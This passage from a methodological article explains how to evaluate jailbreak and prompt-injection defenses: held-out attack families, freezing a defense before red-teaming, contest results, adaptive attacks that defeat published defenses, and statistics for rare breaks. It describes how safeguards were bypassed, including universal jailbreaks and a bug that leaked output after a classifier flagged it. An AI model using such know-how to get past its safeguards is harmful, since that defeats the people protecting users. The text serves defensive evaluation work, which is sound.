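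Someone or something else has to notice the new attack. Piet and colleagues built a second monitor that looks at effects instead of wording. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others and checks whether those succeed too. It caught 51% and 79% of the same two kinds of attack. Because it runs only after a harmful answer, it can help find a new attack but can't stop its first use. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes an alarm for a whole stream of prompts, which signals when attacks have changed enough that developers should investigate, add a new source of training data or recalibrate.

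Alarms can also miss attacks. When Ming and colleagues tested *AdaptiveGuard*, its novelty detector never flagged the two kinds of misinformation, because the prompts looked like ordinary text. AdaptiveGuard therefore never learned them, and it scored 18.8 on misinformation about territory. Sangfor's automatic alarm passes a group of unusual conversations to staff only once the group contains at least 30.

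The delay before an update therefore includes the time to find the attack as well as the time to fix it. A rough estimate of the damage is

attacks that get through = attempts per day × miss rate × (days to find + days to fix)

Suppose attackers try a new method 1,000 times a day, the detector misses 45% of attempts, and the team takes ten days to notice and four more to deploy a fix. About 6,300 attacks get through. Cutting the fix to one day reduces this to 4,950, while keeping the four-day fix but using a detector that misses only 20% reduces it to 2,800. If the team could notice the attack within a day, the faster fix would help more, letting 900 attacks through compared with 1,000 for the better detector.

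This calculation assumes that all successful attacks are equally bad and that the damage adds up slowly. Neither assumption holds if a single answer could help someone build a weapon, or if one injected instruction could empty a bank account. Updating the defense the next day can't undo that harm, so in these cases the detection rate on new families matters from the first attempt.

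## Freezing the defense before red-teaming it

When a team tests a defense on held-out families or on attacks from later months, the people who wrote those attacks usually didn't have that defense in mind. To measure how well it resists adaptive attackers, the team has to keep the finished defense unchanged while trying to break it.

Suppose a team red-teams its detector for four weeks and patches it every Friday. After the last patch, the detector blocks every attack found so far. But the team then releases this version without testing it against any new attacks.

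### The procedure

The team begins once it has finished tuning and has retrained the winning configuration on all eight families.

1. Fix everything that can change an answer. This includes the weights, the threshold, every prompt, the version and settings of the model that the detector protects, and the software that connects them.
2. Compute a checksum for each file and give the list to someone outside the team. Save the system's answers to a few hundred fixed prompts.
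3. Measure the false positive rate of this exact version on harmless prompts from a new source.
4. Write down what will count as a break, who will judge it, and when the test will end.
5. Recruit attackers who had no part in building the defense. Tell them how it works, what counts as a break and what they will earn.
6. Log every attempt, with the version that answered it. Change nothing before the end date.
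7. Run the fixed prompts again to check that the system still behaves as it did. Publish the number of attackers, their hours and attempts, every break, and the false positive rate.

Step 7 matters most when another company hosts part of the system, because that company may change its model or default settings during the test. Answers also vary by chance, so the team should compare how often the system refuses the fixed prompts instead of looking for identical wording.

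### Why the freeze covers the whole system

In the human red-teaming for *Constitutional Classifiers*, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all or nearly all of the target questions. Sharma and colleagues traced this to a software error. The output classifier had flagged the harmful text, but the system could send up to 128 more tokens after the flag. They didn't count this as a classifier failure, which is reasonable if the claim is only about the classifiers. But a real attacker would still have had the answers, and testing the classifier on stored text would not have revealed the problem. While developing the successor, Cunningham and colleagues also found infrastructure bugs that worked as jailbreaks.

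Small changes to prompts can matter as much as software errors. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. In one, the defending model drafts replies to support tickets and must not reveal a referral code. In the six scenarios where they tested adding one paragraph to the defender's instructions, successful attacks fell from 110 in 270 trials to 70 in 270. In two of these scenarios combined, successes fell from 23 in 90 to none, but in another they stayed at 18 in 45.

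Attacks also succeeded more often when the defender started afresh each time (31 of 54 trials) than when it kept the conversation containing earlier attempts (17 of 54). A team that red-teamed the version with memory but deployed the one without would publish an attack success rate far below that of the deployed version. In a related contest where all entrants defended the same model, attack success differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst defending software.

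### What attackers know and earn

Attackers who know how a defense works can do much better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested an automated attack on a defense called MELON. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking program wasn't told about the defense, and 95% of the time when it was given full details. If a team withholds such details from its red-teamers, its test partly measures how long they stay secret. The paper recommends giving human red-teamers the details of any defense in the system.

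Feedback also helps attackers. Sharma and colleagues told participants which of their answers had passed and, for most of the program, let them try once more. A real attacker would usually lack the expertise to judge an answer, so the feedback made the test harder for the defense than real use would be. The payment rules may have made the test easier for the defense, because participants could earn up to $15,000 per report, but an answer qualified once it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so participants had little reason to seek better ones. For the later systems, Cunningham and colleagues raised the maximum to $35,000 and added bonuses for more detailed answers.

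The team has to fix the success criterion in advance because it will be tempted to explain away an embarrassing break. A fixed criterion can still be poor, however. Sharma and colleagues graded answers against lists of key facts taken from an unguarded model's answers, and found that the most successful reports mainly exploited this grading instead of getting around the classifiers. A subject expert should therefore read the answers that pass, using rules the team wrote beforehand.

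### After a break

If the team patches the defense after red-teaming, the results apply only to the old version. The attacks that the red team found are now tuning data. Blocking them shows that the patch works on those attacks, but it shows little about how the new version would handle the next attacker. Before making claims about the new version, the team needs to freeze it and red-team it again.

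The team can protect users during the test by giving them the patched version at once and keeping the frozen copy running only for the red-teamers until the end date. The frozen copy will look worse than a defense whose developers respond quickly, because the test leaves out the fast updates discussed in "Splitting by time".

Replaying old attacks on a new version is a useful check for mistakes, but it can make the new version look much stronger than it is. Jain and colleagues saved the inputs from 62 successful attacks and replayed each set three times against each of three models. The attacker had fitted each attack to one model, and the attacks worked in 67.2% of trials against that model but in only 11.8% against the other two. The difference would probably be smaller between a defense and its patched version, which are more alike than models from different companies, but an attacker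 who started afresh on the new version could still do much better than the replay.

A team can hold out some attacks from training by splitting them by author. Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never entered the training data. However, they also used those exchanges to tune the weights for combining two classifiers. This probably inflated the result for their best combination only slightly, because equal weights did almost as well.

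### A contest with separate phases

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest whose rules required teams to submit their final defenses before the attack phase began. Each defending team had to stop a chatbot from revealing a secret six-character string. A defense consisted of an instruction to the model and up to two filters on its output.

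The organizers accepted 44 of the 72 defenses after checking that the chatbot could still answer ordinary questions. The check used somewhat different questions from those the teams could practice on, so a team couldn't simply tune its defense to pass. Attackers could then practice on every defense without limit, using random secrets. In the scored part, the secret was fixed, each extra chat lowered the attacking team's score, and the team had ten guesses per defense.

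All 44 defenses failed at least once, although only a small share of the chats succeeded.

| Unit | Total | With a successful extraction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 137,063 | 5,461 | 4% |
| Pairs of one attacking team and one defense | 1,186 | 610 | 51% |
| Defenses | 44 | 44 | 100% |

All three percentages describe the same contest. The 4% includes practice chats and abandoned ideas, and it would fall if attackers sent more messages that failed. If a single leak does all the damage, the developer should care most about the bottom row.

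The contest is old, and its rules limited each instruction and filter to 512 characters, so it can't show how strong a defense could be today. But the defenders' job was unusually easy in one respect, because they knew exactly which six characters to protect. The organizers also changed several rules during the contest, including the scoring, while the defenses stayed frozen.

### Published defenses under adaptive attack

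A published defense is already frozen, so other researchers can attack it without any special arrangement. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used automated attacks adjusted to each defense, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

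The prompt injection experiments compared a fixed attack from AgentDojo with an automated search that could try up to 800 times per case. The table gives attack success rates for some of the defenses, with two models as the assistant.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
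| Spotlighting (marks the untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| ProtectAI detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed every time, even with no defense. A developer who added any of these defenses to GPT-5 Mini and ran only that attack could have reported perfect robustness. That result would reflect a weak attack suite rather than an overfitted defense, because the attack also fails when there is no defense to overfit (see "How tuning on the reported attacks inflates measured robustness" for the distinction). We therefore can't use the rise from near zero to over 90% to measure how much the original developers' tuning contributed.

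PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but the assistant completed only 39% of its tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. Spotlighting seems to have helped on GPT-5 Mini, where the search's success rate was 28 percentage points lower than with no defense. That is a large difference for 80 cases, but Nasr and colleagues note that results vary a lot between runs of the search, and they think a larger search budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini.

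They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for a top prize of $8,000 without being told which defenses were in place. Both the people and the search attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on every combination, and the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favors the people, since up to several hundred could attempt each combination and the search ran once. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored below the search.

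The share of submissions that succeed is an even worse measure of a defense's strength here than in the SaTML contest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded in a challenge that used Spotlighting, and 28.8% succeeded in one without it. That doesn't necessarily mean Spotlighting weakened the assistant, because different people may have entered the two challenges, and anyone with a working attack could submit variations of it.

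These results show that the defenses can fail, but give little idea of what an attacker would need to make them fail in practice. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power and access to the detectors' confidence scores. The 12 defenses also aren't a random sample. The researchers left out designs in which the assistant plans its actions before reading any untrusted text, because an attack on such a design is bound to fail in most of their test cases.

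A few months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar result with eight defenses in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They adapted an attack to each defense, and every adapted attack succeeded more than half the time. A ready-made detector flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

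The attackers had full access to the weights of both the agent and the defense, the agents used small models, and there were only 100 test cases. The original attacks succeeded 56% of the time on one undefended agent and 9% on the other. Those attacks were weaker than the adapted ones, so comparing their success rates doesn't show whether the defenses still gave some protection.

### The first attempt and the fifteenth

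At ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Jain and colleagues presented a benchmark that measures how much attackers gain by adapting. Each of three models attacked itself and the other two, in 945 trials of up to 15 rounds. The attacker kept the history of every earlier round, while the defender started each round without it.

| Defending model | Attack success in round 1 | Attack success by round 15 |
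|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. Success was still rising at round 15, so more rounds could produce higher rates.

To check whether more attempts alone raised the success rate, Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 trials when they could see their earlier attempts, and in none of 36 when they could not. On these scenarios, learning from the defender's answers accounted for nearly all of the attackers' success. A test that sends each attack once, or sends 15 unrelated attacks, would have missed this effect.

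A single total can also hide serious weaknesses. In a larger follow-up on a scenario about protecting a password, attackers beat Opus in 30 of 60 trials and Gemini in 3 of 60. In one about deciding whether to accept a research paper, they beat Opus in none of 60 and Gemini in 26. A team that fixes its targets in advance should therefore choose several kinds.

Using several different attackers also helps. The three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, although they had three times as many trials. Language models refuse to attempt some attacks, so Jain and colleagues recommend human red-teamers as well.

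### The prototype and the practical classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* reports on two quite different systems, and the one that withstood over 3,000 hours of human red-teaming was a prototype. About 183 people actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine answered more than six.

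The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product. The 3,000 hours of red-teaming are therefore weak evidence about any system with an acceptable false positive rate.

The refusal rates given earlier, over 95% with the classifiers and 14% without, come from the later, practical system. Sharma and colleagues tested this system, which covered only chemical weapons, with automated attacks. They describe the attacks as held out, which is true for training but doubtful for tuning.

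They built the attacks by combining techniques from published work, their own red-teaming and standard text transformations. Some of these techniques also appeared in the training data. They therefore made a separate set of 5,681 attacks using only techniques that the program that generated varied training examples had never used. This is a sound way to hold out techniques.

But they then tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers, and kept the one that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset while keeping false positives within set limits. They don't mention using separate attacks for this step. It is also unclear whether the 95% comes only from unfamiliar techniques, because Anthropic's summary of the work gives the number of attacks as 10,000.

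Neither problem is likely to explain much of the difference between 14% and 95%, because the researchers chose only two thresholds and the limits on false positives left little room to adjust them. A bigger weakness is that the attacks were fixed in advance, although the researchers had designed some of them to get around classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues also built a version of the practical system that covered the prototype's wider subject, and replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts against it. A smaller share succeeded than against the prototype, where 0.5% did, and the new version refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. They acknowledge that nobody had written those prompts to attack the new version.

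For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system that covered chemical weapons, and it did not change the classifiers during that time. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with what Anthropic considered a borderline case.

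If the test had ended after five days, no attacker would have completely succeeded. The later successes could be explained by practice or by the $10,000 and $20,000 prizes that Anthropic announced on the third day. A team that changes the pay or the end date during a test can't separate the effects of practice and money.

### Comparing systems with few breaks

Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed four successive systems. They counted a break as serious if a single attack got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

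| System | Serious breaks | Queries | Breaks per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

The whole-exchange classifier had less than half the break rate of the separate classifiers. Whether that is more than luck depends on the 15 breaks in the top two rows, because the number of queries hardly matters when breaks are so rare. If the two systems were equally robust and every query were independent, each break would have a probability of 226/(695 + 226) = 0.245 of falling on the whole-exchange classifier. The probability that it would have two or fewer of the 15 is

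Σ C(15, k) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.25, summed from k = 0 to 2

If the new classifier were no better, a split at least this favorable to it would therefore still happen about one time in four. The improvement may well be real, since a classifier that sees the question can better understand the answer, but the counts add little evidence for it. If the true rates were the ones in the table, the researchers would need nearly two million queries on each system to have a good chance of confirming the difference.

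The same calculation for the separate classifiers and the probe-based system gives a probability of about 0.15. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 breaks in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000, and a probability of about 0.045. The pooled result is better evidence that the newer designs are more robust, but pooling mixes tests with different rules.

For the two systems at the bottom of the table, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones for practice. They paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones, so participants had less reason to report an attack that answered six questions, which would still count as serious. Queries also no longer used up credits. If participants sent more casual queries as a result, the break rate would fall without any change in the defense.

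The table also covers only people in the payment program. Nobody in it found an attack that got the two-stage system with the small classifier to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The five breaks in 569,000 queries are therefore a fair summary of the program's results, but they don't measure what the most capable attackers can do.

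### When nobody breaks the defense

A test with no breaks doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

so a team that sees no breaks in n attempts can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. For 100,000 attempts, that is 30 per million. An attacker who could make another 100,000 attempts might therefore still expect up to three successes.

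Human red-teaming violates the assumptions behind this rule. Attempts aren't independent, because one person may send hundreds of variations on an idea that can't work. Their chance of success also changes as people learn. In Anthropic's public test, if the chats were spread evenly over the week, about 214,000 of them took place before anyone completed all eight questions. The rule would have put the success rate below 14 per million, which implies at most 1.2 successes in the remaining 86,000 chats, but four people succeeded.

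Counting people instead of queries is more realistic. None of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak for the prototype, so the rule gives an upper limit of 3/183, or 1.6%. If 1,000 similar people made a similar effort, as many as 16 might succeed. This limit is much higher than one based on queries, and it may still be too low, because people who share ideas aren't independent either.

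The rule also requires the attackers in the test to be a random sample of future attackers. Paid volunteers may be less skilled than the experts who broke the two-stage system, or may stop when the money no longer seems worth the effort. Once one person finds a working attack, others can copy it, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds may jump from a few in a million to more than half.

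## Choosing a design, reporting the result and checking a claim

A defense can do well in one of the three designs and badly in another, because each tests something different. The table compares the designs, with the number of training runs given for the invented team's 40 configurations.

| | Leave-one-family-out | Temporal split | Red-teaming after a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How well does the defense stop a kind of attack that nobody used to build it? | How would a defense built by a certain date have handled the attacks that came next? | Can people who know the defense beat it, and how much effort does it take? |
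| Data needed | Several distinct attack families, and harmless prompts from several sources | Attacks and harmless traffic with reliable dates | No attack data, but a list of targets and a definition of a break |
| Cost | Mostly computing: 1,128 to 2,248 trainings with nested selection | 41 trainings per cutoff date, plus the work of collecting and dating prompts | Mostly people: about 3,700 hours in Anthropic's public test |
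| Main way of failing | Close relatives of the test family stay in the training data | Repeats of old attacks hide a weakness against new ones | The attackers are less skilled or less persistent than real ones |
| Can a team repeat it? | Yes, but families stop being a fair test once the team changes the defense in response to their scores | Yes, because each month brings new data | Yes, but each new version needs a new round, preferably with new attackers |

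A team can run the first two designs on attacks it already has, before paying anyone. Of the three, only red-teaming works for a new product that nobody has attacked yet.

### A sequence for a small team

Suppose the invented team has two people, one machine and a month, and each detector takes two minutes to train.

1. Write down what the detector should flag, how to group attacks into families and what false positive rate is tolerable. Pick ten of the 40 configurations at random. The team has seen no results yet, so they can't influence these choices.
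2. Put the latest two months of attacks and harmless traffic in a folder that nobody opens. The team has to do this before anyone reads the attacks.
3. Run nested selection on the older data. If the team trains each pair of absent families once, this takes 28 × 10 + 8 = 288 trainings. It gives the team its only estimate for families chosen in advance to be absent.
4. Choose a configuration using all eight families and train it on all of them, so that the deployed detector has no deliberate gaps. This takes 81 more trainings, which brings the total computing time to about 12 hours.
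5. Freeze the detector, open the folder and score it once, with separate rates for old and new families. This is the first test of the detector that the team will actually deploy, and it includes current harmless traffic.
6. Pay three outsiders to attack the frozen detector for two days each, and tell them how it works. This step comes last because people cost more than computing, and a later patch would make their results out of date.

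The last step provides only about 48 hours of attacks. If one of the outsiders breaks the detector, the team learns something important, but if nobody does, that is weak evidence of robustness. If the prompts have no reliable dates, the team can put two whole attack families in the folder instead.

### A sequence for a high-stakes safeguard

A filter that stops a chatbot from helping someone build a weapon needs a stricter sequence, because a single failure could be disastrous.

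1. State the claim before testing. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the developer sets out to show that an assistant's expected large-scale harm stays below a threshold, and experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Setting the threshold first stops the developer from fitting it to the results.
2. Ask an outside evaluator to collect several attack families and keep them secret. Developers can't tune on attacks they have never seen, even by accident.
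3. Run nested selection on the developers' own families, and choose the configuration that does best on its worst family. Attackers will look for the weakest point, so a high average is less useful here.
4. Freeze the whole system and have the evaluator test it once on the secret families, with a minimum score agreed in advance. A system that fails this test isn't worth an expensive red-teaming exercise.
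5. Give independent attackers full details, several weeks and good pay. Record how many harmful requests each person gets answered and how long it takes. The example safety case turns these records into a curve for each attacker, which shows how much effort misuse requires.
6. If someone breaks the system, patch it, freeze it again and return to step 4 with new secret families and new attackers. The budget should cover at least two rounds, or the developers may be tempted to release a patch that nobody has attacked.
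7. After release, score each month's attacks separately, because attackers will change their methods.

The red team may still have less time or expertise than a real attacker. The draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, suggests making the red team's task easier to compensate, for example by giving it more access to the model or splitting a hard task into parts. It also suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk developers estimate before release and the risk they expect in real use, with a larger margin when the risk is more severe or less certain.

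### What to report

Suppose the invented team's nested evaluation gives detection rates of 97, 95, 93, 90, 88, 81, 62 and 40% on the eight held-out families. The mean is 80.75%. An attacker who knew all eight rates would use only the last family, and 60% of attempts would go undetected. The team should therefore publish every family's rate and state the lowest next to the mean.

Attackers can also try several techniques on the same request. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each example against all the attacks together, so that the defense succeeds on an example only if every attack on it fails. If the eight families apply eight different techniques to the same 500 requests, the detector can catch all eight versions of at most 40% of the requests. If its misses are independent, it catches all eight versions of about 14%, the product of the eight detection rates. An attacker who tried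 every technique would then succeed with about 86% of requests, although the mean detection rate is 80.75%.

The team should measure all eight rates at the same target false positive rate. Because it sets a new threshold in each fold, it should also publish each fold's measured false positive rate on harmless test prompts. With 1,000 harmless prompts, a measured rate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points.

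The team should state how many configurations it compared, including those it tried by hand. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends that evaluators record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. It also recommends labeling each run as debugging, development or a final test. These labels let the team count how often it used the test set, and it should publish that count even if it is high.

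### Error bars over families

The usual error bar treats all 4,000 prompts as independent. The standard error of the mean is then √(0.8075 × 0.1925 / 4,000), or 0.62 points, and the 95% interval is 80.75% ± 1.2 points. This interval is about right for new prompts from the same eight families but far too narrow for new families, because prompts from the same family tend to succeed or fail together.

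For an estimate about new families, the sample is the eight family rates. Their standard deviation is 19.9 points, so the standard error of their mean is 19.9/√8 = 7.0 points. With only eight values, the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.365 (from the t distribution with seven degrees of freedom) instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is therefore 80.75% ± 16.6 points, or 64% to 97%. The 4,000 prompts estimate the mean rate for new families about as precisely as 31 prompts would if each came from a different family.

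*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on statistical methods for testing language models, draws on economists' work on clustered data, in which observations come in related groups. The standard clustered formula adds up the errors within each family before squaring them. Here it gives a standard error of 6.6 points and, with the usual multiplier, a margin of ±12.9. This margin is too narrow because the formula assumes many clusters, and the team has only eight families.

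NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. A test with attack families also needs to distinguish new prompts from new families.

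| What the team wants to predict | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| The result on the same 4,000 prompts | None, if the detector always gives the same answer |
| The result on new prompts from the same eight families | ±1.1 points |
| The average result on new families | ±16.6 points |

The second margin is slightly smaller than the ±1.2 above because it takes account of the fixed number of prompts from each family.

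Keller and colleagues also demonstrate mixed models, which split the variation in results into separate sources. For the invented team, a suitable model is

logit(p) = μ + a + b + g

where p is the probability that a particular configuration catches a prompt from a particular family, and logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). The constant μ sets the overall level, a is the configuration's general strength, b is how easy the family is to detect, and g is how much better or worse the configuration does on that family than a and b would predict. Variation in g is the main source of optimism in the worked example in "How tuning on the reported attacks inflates measured robustness". The UK's AI Security Institute has published a related framework for evaluations with a hierarchical structure.

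These models are most useful when some families are small. Suppose the detector caught four of the ten prompts from one family. If the other families averaged about 81% and varied as much as in the example, a mixed model might estimate that family's true rate at about 55% instead of 40%, because a low score on ten prompts is partly due to chance. That estimate is sensible, but it makes the worst family look better, so the team should also publish the raw count.

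A better model can't make up for having few families. If detection rates are normally distributed across families, results from eight families show only that the standard deviation is probably between 13 and 40 points.

Even the margin of ±16.6 points is approximate. Any two of the eight detectors share six of their seven training families, so their errors may be correlated, but the calculation assumes they are independent. A correlation of 0.1 would widen the margin to about ±23 points. The rates are also far from normally distributed, with six above 80% and two well below.

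The most serious problem is that the attack families in a study are not a random sample of the ones attackers will use, and no error bar can correct for this.

The interval is also for the average over many new families, so the next family could fall well outside it. If the next family were drawn from the same population as the eight, it would have a one in nine chance of being harder than all of them. The chance is probably higher when attackers are looking for something the detector misses.

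### Who should keep the secret attacks

The easiest way to keep a test set secret is to give it to a colleague who didn't work on the defense. This prevents most accidental leaks, but the colleague has the same employer and deadline as the developers. An outside evaluator has less reason to let the developers retest the defense.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) argues that leakage and contamination are the most important problems in evaluating generative AI, and that competitions already have effective measures against them, developed to stop entrants from cheating. Government agencies can also test models on data that their developers haven't seen. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026, does this in an isolated environment. Its first three tasks are image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet test safeguards.

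Testing a defense on its developers' own servers can reveal a secret attack, because the test prompts may end up in logs that the developers can read. The evaluator can avoid this by running the defense on its own machines, or can use each attack family only once.

The evaluator also has to decide how much to publish. Readers need a score for each family, but developers who learn that their defense caught only 40% of encoded prompts will work on encoded prompts. The evaluator can publish all the scores and test the next version on new families.

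When an evaluator keeps its attacks secret, outsiders can't check whether they are effective. According to techUK (2024), a trade association, the UK institute planned to keep details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. NIST, in advice on preventing cheating in evaluations, says evaluators can share a representative subset of tasks and still keep a held-out test set. For a safeguard, the evaluator could also publish each attack family's success rate against an undefended model. If a family fails even without the defense, its failure against the defended model is little evidence that the defense works.

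Preregistration means giving someone else a dated plan before any results exist. The plan should include the grouping rule, the configurations, the false positive rate, the main score and the definition of a break. Otherwise, the team could change its headline result in several ways without changing the detector, as the eight detection rates show.

| Decision after seeing the results | Headline detection rate |
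|---|---|
| Publish the mean of all eight families | 80.75% |
| Merge the two worst families into one | 85.0% |
| Drop the worst family as out of scope | 86.6% |
| Publish the median instead of the mean | 89.0% |

Each of these decisions is defensible, and a reader who sees only the final number can't tell that the team made them afterwards. A plan prevents this, but it doesn't make weak attacks stronger or remove copies of the test attacks from the training data.

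### What official guidance asks for

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in February 2025, sets out five steps. Developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The evidence can come from red-teaming, automated tests or fixed tests on existing datasets, and third parties should gather or assess some of it. The institute's summary of the principles doesn't require testing on attacks that were absent from tuning. A developer could therefore follow the five steps as summarized and still report a score on the attacks it used to set the threshold.

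The US draft is more specific about red-teaming. NIST recommends setting a goal and a measure of success in advance, using a red team independent of the developer, and giving that team at least as much information as a real attacker would have. It also recommends that developers who add safeguards in response to the findings consider red-teaming again with those safeguards in place. These recommendations have much in common with the freeze procedure, but none of the nine on red-teaming includes testing with unseen attack families. A separate recommendation to avoid overlap between training and test data applies to tests of a model's capabilities, not its safeguards.

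The clearest rule about tuning comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, though its guidance explicitly excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming. The Network calls tuning on the data used for the reported results "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in drawing out a model's full capabilities. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, with no overlap.

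The rule would also have to change to test a defense against new kinds of attack. A random quarter of the hypothetical team's prompts would include some from every family, so the team would have to hold out two whole families instead.

According to the same guidance, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that their results hold in real-world conditions. A safeguard tested only on the attacks used to tune it would arguably fail that requirement, but the guidance doesn't describe the requirement as a rule about unseen attacks. More specific guidance may follow. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute described how it would work with industry on the technical practices that frontier AI developers most urgently need.

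### Checking a claim

Here is an invented abstract for a detector called Hedgerow:

> We present Hedgerow, a jailbreak detector trained on 60,000 prompts. It catches 98.7% of attacks in our test set and 96.2% of unseen attacks from three held-out datasets, with few false positives, and outperforms five existing detectors. None of 2,000 adaptive attacks succeeded.

These eight questions are a starting point. Carlini and colleagues warn against following a checklist without thinking, because a defense can pass every item and still be useless.

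1. How often does it flag harmless inputs? "Few false positives" could mean 0.1% or 5%. Without a number, neither detection rate means much.
2. What exactly was unseen? The three datasets may contain the same techniques as the training data in different words. The paper should give its grouping rule and the results of a search for copies.
3. How did the developers choose the configuration? The abstract doesn't give the number of configurations or the data used to compare them. If the developers used the three held-out datasets to choose, the 96.2% is too high.
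4. How bad was the worst family? If 96.2% is the simple average of three rates, the lowest is at least 88.6%. If the developers pooled all the prompts, Hedgerow could have missed every attack in a dataset that supplied 3.8% of them.
5. Did the existing detectors get the same treatment? The developers should have set every detector to the same false positive rate and used the same rule to choose its settings.
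6. Would the attacks have worked without the defense? If the 2,000 attacks also fail against an unprotected model, their failure against Hedgerow shows nothing.
7. Who attacked it, and what did they know? If the 2,000 attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.15%. But they could also be 2,000 variations on one bad idea by a program that knew nothing about Hedgerow. The paper should also say whether anyone changed the detector during the test.
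8. Who decided whether an attack had succeeded? Rando and colleagues point out that a defense can get a perfect score by using the same language model to block answers that the evaluators use to judge them.

The abstract alone supports only a modest conclusion, which is that Hedgerow probably recognizes most attacks like those in its training data, at an unknown cost in false alarms. An abstract for the invented team's detector could be much more informative:

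> We compared 40 configurations of a jailbreak detector and never used a test family to choose among them. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, the detectors caught an average of 81% of attacks from eight families absent from training and tuning (approximate 95% interval 64% to 97%). They caught 40% of attacks from the family they detected least well. We then trained a final detector on all eight families and froze it. Six paid attackers who knew how it worked needed 31 hours in total to break it.
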